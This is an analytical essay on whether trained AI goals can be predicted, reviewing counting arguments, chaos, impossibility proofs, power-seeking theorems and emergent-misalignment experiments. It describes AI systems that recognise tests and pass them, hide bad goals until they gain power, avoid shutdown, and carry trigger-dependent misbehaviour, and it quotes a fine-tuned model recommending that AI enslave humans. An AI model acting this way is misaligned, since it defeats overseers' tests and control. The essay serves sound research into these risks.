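Belrose and Pope are right that nobody should treat all goals as equally likely. But their evidence from addition doesn't settle the matter, because developers can see when a network that has merely memorised sums fails on new ones, whereas a capable AI with the wrong goal might recognise a test and pass it. Belrose and Pope also put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much too confident, since refuting one argument for scheming does not make scheming improbable. They do offer some positive evidence, such as that networks tend to learn rules whose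 outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. This evidence is useful but far too weak to support an estimate that low.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Byrnes concedes that counting is negligible evidence about systems that cannot yet scheme. In the discussion of the 2026 post, one defender of counting arguments gave made-up odds as an illustration, rising from practically zero for a network with random weights to about 50% after training. The defender added that almost all the work is finding out how training changes the odds.

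### Natural selection or selective breeding?

The book's examples come from evolution, and critics doubt that evolution is a good guide to training. Hanson objects that the argument would apply equally to our descendants, who will also change through selection and culture. If knowing how a mind was selected doesn't help us predict what it will want, we should fear our descendants as much as we fear AI. Some people Hanson spoke to answered that AI will change faster, and others that human desires are less pliable. Hanson replied that culture also changes values quickly and makes people quite pliable.

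Hanson's version is stronger than Yudkowsky and Soares need. They can admit that an observer could have predicted a taste for sweet food, and insist only that nobody could have predicted ice cream. But this defence weakens their argument, because if training makes the broad features of a goal predictable, developers can try to choose safe ones.

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, since developers deliberately shape training. If people were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, Christiano expects they would probably have those traits, at least across the present range of human behaviour. But the breeding might stop working if their abilities went far beyond ours. This conclusion is much more tentative than the book's, and more hopeful.

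Dogs, the obvious case, are calmer around people than wolves are, and according to the essay on selective breeding, attacks come mostly from breeds that people selected for aggression. The essay also grants that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it might decide to replace us with better owners. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich question a related claim by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, that natural selection will give AI systems instincts for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry regards an animal as domesticated if people control its breeding. AI models meet this test because developers decide which ones to build and release.

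However, breeders do not always get what they want. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* describes a 1908 newspaper story about a dog that received steak for rescuing children from the Seine and then began pushing children in.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but think the difference makes things worse. They explain in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that natural selection had to fit its designs into about 750 megabytes of DNA, so the easiest way to build a creature that looked like a good friend was often to build one that really was a good friend. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight,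 over a thousand times as much as the DNA. It has room to store patterns of friendly conversation without being friendly.

This is a good reason not to expect human virtues to appear in AI by themselves. But the extra room also lets developers convey far more about what they want than any breeder could. If the two processes differ as much as Yudkowsky and Soares say, squirrels and taste buds can illustrate how training might go wrong but provide little evidence about how often it will.

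### Where complexity comes in

Most of the argument does not depend on complexity science. Many drives fit the same training because limited evidence fits many hypotheses, a familiar problem in statistics and philosophy. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* also reaches its pessimistic conclusion without mentioning complexity. It argues that an AI capable enough to know it is in training will seek the highest reward to avoid being changed, whatever it ultimately wants. Its reward then depends on its ability and not on its goal, so training no longer shapes the goal. This could be wrong, since developers might instil a good goal before the AI reaches that stage, and the goal might last. But showing that complex systems are sometimes predictable would not refute it.

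Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to chaos theory when they discuss an AI that reflects on its goals and changes them. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they expect "subtle shifts in initial conditions to result in vastly different endpoints". Their evidence is that several people they know trace their adult philosophy to one thought they had at about age six. Nobody can check whether those people would have reached a different philosophy without that thought. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't estimate how fast small differences between goals would grow, whereas Lorenz did estimate this for errors in weather forecasts.

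Reflection might even reduce such differences. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that keeps modifying itself will probably settle into stable preferences. If many different starting preferences lead to the same stable ones, reflection would make the final goals easier to predict. They also argue that an AI will use its current preferences to choose its future ones, so alien goals will tend to stay alien. By the same reasoning, good goals should also tend to persist. They answer that an AI may have kind impulses without valuing them, and may discard them once it can reason about what it wants. Whether developers can train an AI to value its own kindness depends on training methods, and we cannot infer the answer from the system's complexity.

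The supplement also calls the difficulty of predicting an AI's goals "overdetermined", because people already know of many complications and should expect others. But a long list of complications does not show that they add up to a bad outcome. In the model of the British lockdown, large errors about individual industries mostly cancelled out in the total. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a critical response to the book, complains that the book offers no theory that data could refute. This is fair criticism of the claim about complications, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not say which ones to expect or how large they will be. The book also suggests that the link between training and goals may not be predictable even in principle. Showing this would take a proof, and a proof about the worst possible systems would not be enough.

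### Chaos as a limit on AI

Other writers have used unpredictability to argue that AI is less dangerous than people fear. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos would prevent even a machine with unlimited intelligence from making some predictions, if it still had to obey the laws of physics. Heninger (2023) worked out an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, which turns an error the width of an atom into one the width of a bumper. Knowing the starting position 25 times more accurately would add only two bounces to the forecast.

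Heninger and Johnson applied this to stories of AI takeover in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), published by AI Impacts, the research group they worked for. In one such story, an AI says something that slightly alters a listener's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events that ends in deadly factories. No intelligence could plan that chain, because some link in it would be chaotic. They also doubt that an AI could learn to manipulate people by simulating their brains, since chaos among neurons typically makes detailed predictions fail in less than a second.

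Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, and that people can sometimes remove or control a system's chaos. They also reject the stronger conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete successfully with a superintelligence, because many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable.

Their argument therefore makes it less plausible that an AI would win by foreseeing everything, but it does not rule out simpler ways of gaining power. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do, but denies that these limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a capable AI would choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another commenter, replying to the pinball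 article, notes that control usually means avoiding situations that require genius.

These replies are convincing. If an AI can plan around what it cannot predict, so can developers. They can favour training methods whose results are easier to predict, and check a model at many points instead of relying on one forecast made before training. Two problems that don't come from chaos could limit this. Competition may leave developers too little time, and an AI that hides its goals would make the checks less useful.

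## What proofs show about predicting AI

Some writers cite theorems to argue that advanced AI is unpredictable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, for example, uses results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to conclude that sufficiently powerful AI models will show "irreducible and unpredictable behavior". A proof would be much stronger support than AI's resemblance to sandpiles. But most of these theorems are worst-case results, meaning that no method works on every possible system, so some method might still work on the systems people actually build.

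### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and input, which will happen. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

If someone had written such a program, called H, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D would read the text of any program and use H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. D would then run forever if H predicted that the program would halt, and halt if H predicted that it would run forever. When given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H predicted, so H would be wrong about at least one program.

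In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever prints the word "attack". You could then find out whether a program P halts by writing a new program that runs P silently and then prints "attack". The new program prints "attack" only if P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

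### Can a program check for harm?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same construction to harm, replacing the printed word with a routine that harms people. A program that could decide, for every program and input, whether running it would harm anyone could also solve the halting problem. They concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence, in the sense of blocking the actions that would do harm and allowing all others.

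Alfonseca and colleagues' proof about arbitrary programs is correct, but to apply it to superintelligence they also assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, so that checking it amounts to checking all programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about controlling AI, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

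*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that developers need to check particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The response also points out that being able to run any program is different from running arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons. Developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

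An AI agent that writes and runs its own code does not meet that last condition, but its developers can still limit how long the code runs and what it can access. Whether a program will print "attack" within a billion steps is decidable, because anyone can run it for that many steps and check.

The theorem also does not rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. Such a checker would never let a harmful program through, but it would block some harmless ones, which Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment does not allow.

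Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proving them safe, and are rightly confident that a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. The Cambridge researchers agree that complex AI may be very hard to predict in practice. That worry is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem.

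### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's idea is that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to a later state. This is partly proved and partly conjectured. Computer scientists have proved that some problems need at least a certain amount of computation, whatever method is used. And because the cellular automaton Rule 110 can carry out any computation, it follows from Turing's argument that no method can answer every question about what its patterns eventually do. Individual questions can still be easy. For example, a row of all white cells stays white under Rule 110, so we can predict the billionth row without computing the ones before it.

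Wolfram's broader claim about complex-looking processes is still a conjecture, and a process can look complicated yet have a shortcut. Rule 150, which is chaotic, sets a cell's colour by whether the number of black cells among that cell and its two neighbours is odd or even. After 1,024 steps, the cell's colour depends in the same way on just three cells of the original row: the one in its own position and the ones 1,024 places to either side. A similar jump exists for every power of two, so a computer can cover 1,000 steps in six jumps.

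*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) lists computational irreducibility beside Rice's theorem as a well-established impossibility result, but irreducibility is only a conjecture. To apply it to an AI's goals, someone would have to show that the goals can't be predicted without running the full training. Scaling laws already predict one result of training, the loss, without a full run.

Irreducibility also does not prevent people from predicting a process by running it. Developers can run a copy of a model before releasing it to see what it does, but they have to guess which situations it will encounter once it is in use.

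### Predicting an agent smarter than you

Yampolskiy's own theorem is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a superintelligence will take to achieve its goals, even if people know those goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be equally smart. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

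At most, this argument shows that someone can't predict every decision without help. When a superhuman chess program can checkmate in one move, a weak player can predict that it will. Someone who doesn't understand chess can predict the program's other moves too, by running a copy of it.

Yampolskiy concedes that the result does not rule out better-than-chance statistical prediction. Chess programs show how useful such prediction can be. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. A stronger player's victory is easier to predict, even though its individual moves are harder to predict.

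The theorem gives little support to the argument that training produces unpredictable goals, because it assumes the goals are known. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that we could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligences if we knew their values. Yampolskiy's proof does not address whether developers can know those values, which is the question in dispute.

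### Infinitely many goals fit any set of tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan's Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* summarises a proof he published in the journal *AI & Society*. In his example, a model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit every observation made before that date, so no test could have distinguished them. The date has passed, but the example works with any later one. Arvan concludes that safety tests can never reliably show what a model has learned.

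But this holds for every inference from past to future. All the sunrises on record fit the rule that the sun rises every day, but also the rule that it rises every day until next Tuesday. A friend's twenty years of honesty are consistent with a plan to start lying tomorrow. Arvan begins with the huge number of parameters in a language model, but his argument does not depend on complexity, because infinitely many rules also fit the record of a thermostat.

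The same argument would also defeat Arvan's own remedy. He thinks we can keep AI adequately aligned only in the way we keep people aligned, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But our only evidence that deterrence works comes from past cases, and those cases also fit infinitely many rules under which it later stops working.

Arvan's example is more worrying than the one about the sun, because an AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it had power, but no such reason to wait for an arbitrary date. Developers therefore need evidence besides good behaviour in tests, such as how training shaped the model or what happens inside it. Arvan replies that studies of a model's inner workings also cover only a few of the situations it could meet. That is true, but it shows only that the evidence is incomplete. The probability of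 the bad rule depends on training, as in the dispute over counting arguments, and Arvan's proof doesn't estimate it.

### Certifying that a model is aligned

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, asks whether anyone could certify that a system is aligned. An ideal certificate would have three properties. It would never pass a misaligned system, it would pass every aligned one on the full range of inputs, and a computer could produce it in a reasonable time. ("Reasonable" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.) Agarwal proves that no method can have all three, but that a method can have any two:

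| What the method gives up | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An exhaustive solver | May take exponentially long |
| Full coverage | A check of a limited range of inputs | No guarantee outside that range |
| Certainty | Benchmarks and trials by human testers | May pass a misaligned system |

Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest cases. Another obstacle is that a checker that only tries inputs and looks at the outputs can never test an unlimited number of inputs. Developers are in a better position than such a checker because they can also inspect the weights. Agarwal adds that nobody has a mathematical definition of alignment, so calling a model "99% aligned" is meaningless until someone supplies one.

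Real computers have finite memory, which removes undecidability in principle. A machine with $M$ bits of memory has $2^M$ possible states, so if it receives no new input, it must halt or repeat a state within that many steps. This helps little in practice, because 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the impossibility of an ideal certificate to finite machines, though it notes that only some worst-case properties are this hard to check.

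In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses Agarwal's proof and other hardness results to argue that alignment is not solvable, meaning that nobody can reliably guarantee it in all the open-ended conditions a system might meet. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to check. Großmann also argues, separately, that even aligned systems can do harm together.

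Großmann argues that worst-case reasoning is justified because a general guarantee has to cover rare cases too. Rare failures also add up. A system that fails once in ten million uses will fail 100 times a day if people use it a billion times a day. This is a good reason not to accept a low failure rate as proof of safety. But how much those 100 failures matter depends on whether they are rude replies or attacks on a power grid, and hardness results don't show which they are.

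### Programs that people can check completely

Suppose a program controls a pump that keeps a basement dry. Every minute, the program reads the water level, a whole number from 0 to 100. It turns the pump on at 80 or more, turns it off at 20 or less, and otherwise leaves it alone. We want to prove that the program always turns the pump on, or keeps it on, when the level is 80 or more.

There are 101 levels and the pump is either on or off, so only 202 situations are possible. In 42 of them the level is at least 80, and in all 42 the pump ends up on. The program stores nothing from earlier minutes, so this check covers every minute it will run. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because we chose a program simple enough to check. The proof does not cover a broken sensor or a power cut.

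In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build AI from parts they have proved safe, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. They point out that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If its input is $L$ bits long, a computer can in principle check all $2^L$ possible inputs. That is about a million inputs for 20 bits, but about $10^{30}$ for 100 bits, which would take some 40 trillion years to check at a billion a second.

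Checking inputs one by one is often unnecessary. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units (the units between input and output) to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast method that tracks the range of possible values at each layer could guarantee this for 49% of that square but not for 64%. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but it mainly shows that the fast method is imprecise. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide the square into at most

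$$1 + 32 + \frac{32 \times 31}{2} = 529$$

pieces. Within each piece the output changes linearly, so its lowest value is at a corner. A computer can find all the corners almost instantly and settle whether the network meets the requirement everywhere. With 32 inputs instead of two, however, there could be $2^{32}$ pieces, or about four billion, and large language models have vastly more units than this.

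According to *The Alignment Trap* (2025), developers must limit what their systems can do, accept some risk they cannot eliminate, or find approaches that do not depend on this kind of verification. A company that limits its model to keep it checkable may lose customers to one that does not.

Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding design, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. The system never gives an output that the checker would reject, even if nobody understands the original model. But running the checker takes extra time, the default answers may be less useful, and someone still has to write a checker that detects harm. That is easy for the pump but extremely hard for general advice or computer code. Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to combine a safety requirement with a mathematical model of the world and a program that checks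 one against the other. Großmann similarly argues that its guarantees are only as good as the requirement and the model.

### A theorem that supports prediction

Some proofs suggest that people can predict something about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in many environments, an agent does best for most goals by keeping its options open.

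In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a numerical reward, and always chooses the moves that bring it the most reward. If it can go to any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and must stay in the one it chooses, then an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will choose the state with the highest reward. Among all the ways to assign four different rewards to these states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter, and the agent does best to avoid it in the other three-quarters. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, avoiding it is best in 99% of the assignments.

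Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ now, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the next step's reward compared with the present one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

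The result also applies to richer environments. If we keep the rules of Pac-Man but change what earns points, under most scoring systems the player still does best by not dying immediately.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must choose perfectly in a finite world it can fully observe, and the results on avoiding shutdown apply to agents that maximize long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They also give an example in which the move that leads to more power is best only a third of the time, so keeping more options open does not always mean gaining more power.

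Later work relaxes the first assumption. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to agents whose choices fall slightly short of optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with the weaker condition that changing some setting of the decision-maker can redirect it from one outcome to another. A decision-maker that picks the same outcome whatever its settings does not meet this condition.

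Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. If they reward a model highly for shutting down when asked, the model has that reward function, even if it is rare among all the possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to choose good rewards but reply that this may be hard. Thorstad answers that the theorem does not establish this difficulty, so someone has to argue for it.

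Thorstad also thinks it is much too quick to infer that an AI that avoids shutdown would disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might similarly find power useful but be unwilling to do terrible things to get it. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast of catastrophe, but a weaker one to the modest prediction that an agent with long-term goals will often have some reason to avoid shutdown. Developers can test for that tendency without knowing the agent's exact goal.

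Together these proofs show that no practical method can certify every possible AI in every situation, but they are little help in predicting the goals of a particular trained system. Suppose a developer trains one model to be accurate and another to flatter its users. Rice's theorem and the fact that infinitely many rules fit any set of tests apply equally to both models. We would still expect the second to flatter people more, because we know how the developer trained each one, and none of the proofs takes that into account.

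## Experiments on predicting what training does

Predicting the side effects of training is harder and more useful than predicting that a model trained to flatter people will flatter them. Researchers study side effects by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a chosen set of examples) and then testing it on subjects the examples did not cover. These experiments are the most direct evidence on the unpredictability argument, because they measure what AI training does.

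### A model trained on insecure code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, to write insecure code. They used 6,000 programming requests, each followed by an answer with a security flaw (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). The data contained only code, and nothing in it labelled the code as insecure.

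The group wanted to know whether a model can describe habits it picked up in training. When they asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its code, it answered 15 out of 100, which was a fair rating. But it also rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, so they asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised the Nazis, and one recommended that AI enslave humans.

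Betley and colleagues called this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for answers in code.

*On Emergent Misalignment* describes further experiments that narrowed down the cause. Models stayed aligned when they were trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user in each example had requested for a computer security class. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and it seems to matter whether the examples imply bad intent. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. It then became misaligned only when the trigger was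 present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

### The survey of researchers

Before publishing, the group gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, said the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted the results either. The survey was a sensible precaution, because many people called the results obvious once they had read them.

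The survey is good evidence for the unpredictability argument, because a small and apparently limited change to training had a large effect that specialists did not expect. But Evans gave no figures, so we do not know how improbable they thought it was. The surprise also shows only what people understood at the time. Later forecasts should improve if the researchers simply lacked the right theory, but a better theory would not help much with the next experiment if training were chaotic as the weather is.

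Yudkowsky also thought this was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that the model's good behaviours, such as writing secure code and treating people well, had become linked, so that training could strengthen or weaken them together. He did not expect the link to last in a superintelligence, but while it lasts, it makes the side effects of training easier to predict, because one broad tendency affects many behaviours.

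### A learned persona

Researchers at OpenAI proposed an explanation in June 2025. A model learns in pre-training to imitate many personas, including malicious and sarcastic ones, because they all appear in its training text. The flawed data contains the sort of answers that someone giving bad advice on purpose would write. Fine-tuning on it therefore strengthens that persona, and the model takes on the rest of the persona's behaviour too.

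In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this by examining GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder to break these activations into separate features, each active on only some inputs. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had increased most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then turned these features up in the original model to see which ones caused misalignment.

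Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most important was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change.

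The persona account also fits results from other kinds of data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight caused broad misalignment to a similar degree, and more of it than insecure code did. The effect was easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken during bad fine-tuning, and that restoring them can also realign the model.

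Krakauer and colleagues would count this as a step towards emergence in their sense, because a few features predict a good deal about a model with billions of weights. The toxic persona feature can also give early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the feature's activation rose noticeably at 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and they acknowledge that finding an unknown one would be harder.

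A misalignment rate of about 5% is weak evidence that a model has taken on a malicious persona. *Position* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning models on harmless but unusual preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. After training on a taste for toilet humour and the like, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5%). An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on bad code. Either harmless data can cause mild misalignment, or the automated judge counts some merely odd answers as misaligned.

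Much higher rates of misalignment are harder to dismiss. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected 1,344 answers from each of three fine-tuned models and found misalignment in 27% of answers from the model trained on bad medical advice, 27% from the one trained on bad sports advice and 35% from the one trained on bad financial advice.

### Screening data before training

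Researchers at Anthropic used the idea of a persona to check training data before training. They take a trait such as flattery, average the model's activations over flattering answers, and subtract the average over answers that do not flatter. The difference, called a persona vector, is a direction in the model's activation space. Training on a set of answers that lies further along this direction than the model's own answers is likely to make the model more flattering.

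Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose activations average (4, 1) for flattering answers and (2, 1) for frank ones. Only the first number differs, so the direction of flattery is an increase in that number. If activations average (3.5, 6) for the training answers and (2.5, 2) for the model's own answers to the same questions, the training answers lie one unit further towards flattery.

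VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* reports that this measure, called projection difference, is highly predictive of how a model's behaviour will shift, so developers can flag and remove risky data before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the questions in an individual test before fine-tuning can also help predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards.

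A persona vector detects only the trait it was built for. In the example, the second number differs by four units, but a check for flattery doesn't measure it. If that number represented a failure nobody had thought of, the data would pass the check. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) makes this criticism of its own screen, which covered eight traits. The researchers compared two ways of training a model, one of which led to misalignment, on the same seven false facts. Only the flattery direction separated the two sets of data for all seven facts, and the researchers did not expect the same signal in data written differently.

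### Forecasting failures from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such forecasts so far. It has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks for the probability that training a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure more common.

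Ten of the datasets were meant to cause one kind of failure in one subject, with examples subtle enough to pass an automated safety check. Six contained harmless questions and answers. The other 16 came from real training data, most of them with bad examples mixed in to make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the total.

To determine which failures emerged, Chen and colleagues trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, asking each question 20 times. In one question, a user asks for approval to put all their savings into high-risk investments. Three of the possible replies are sensible, and the fourth is enthusiastic agreement. A failure counted as having emerged if the model chose the bad replies significantly more often than before training, and if the increase was larger than harmless training would explain.

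The final test used 426 questions about the five strongest models and unseen datasets. Both the models and the datasets were new to the forecasters. The failure appeared in about 22% of cases.

Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts mainly in two ways. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities:

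$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the forecast and $y_i$ is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two failures that emerged, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three that did not. Pairing each failure that emerged with each one that did not gives six pairs. The failure that emerged has the higher probability in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.19.

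AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the forecaster halved every probability, the AUROC would stay the same but the Brier score would change. The Brier score also needs a baseline, because failures were fairly rare. Someone who said 22% every time would have scored

$$0.22 \times (1 - 0.22)^2 + 0.78 \times 0.22^2 = 0.134 + 0.038 = 0.172.$$

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
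| Always 22% | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| Frontier models prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 | |
| Inkling, a model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| Four signals combined by a statistical formula | 0.80 | 0.134 |

Frontier models performed close to chance when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. On a version of the test in which half the failures had emerged, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%. The models did no better when asked to forecast the effects of their own training, with an AUROC of 0.45.

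The best forecaster used logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, to combine four signals available before training. Two were how often the failure in question had emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model chose the bad option before training. The other two came from an AI auditor, which read the dataset and judged how strongly the data pushed towards that failure and how strongly they pushed towards whichever failure they encouraged most.

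The forecaster's Brier score was about 22% lower than the score from always predicting the actual rate, which was also 22%. The improvement is real but modest, and this comparison slightly understates it, since nobody would know the exact rate in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well when given the same four signals, but its probabilities were so badly scaled that always predicting 22% would have scored better.

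The formula relied mostly on how strong the data's worst tendency was, whichever failure the question was about. The persona account would lead us to expect this, because training on data that encourage one kind of bad behaviour tends to produce other kinds too. An effect that surprised specialists in early 2025 had become the main input to a forecast by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the view that training is unpredictable in principle.

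The forecaster is not yet a reliable safety tool. Chen and colleagues used it to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations for training chatbots. On multiple-choice questions, models trained on the filtered data generally showed the smallest rise in misalignment. In longer, open-ended conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster may therefore predict partly how a model answers multiple-choice questions and only partly how it behaves. Each dataset also had only about 1,000 examples, far fewer than developers use to train a commercial model, and every question named the failure to look for.

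### When training on one value changes others

Training models on good values can have side effects too. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In October 2026, they tested how well such effects can be predicted. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and trained copies of four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then measured how each copy's support for all 66 values changed, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

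If a model follows a value in a share $a$ of its scenarios before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a} \ \text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a' - a}{a} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a model favors honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training on humility raises this share to 80%, it closes half the gap to 100%, so $G$ is 0.5. If training lowers the share to 45%, the share has fallen by a quarter, so $G$ is −0.25.

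Liu and colleagues predicted that training on one value would help another more if the two were similar. They measured similarity in several ways and checked each with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the effects is right and 0 if it is unrelated to the real order. The correlation was 0.05 when they compared written descriptions of the values and up to 0.45 when they compared the model's activations while it applied the values.

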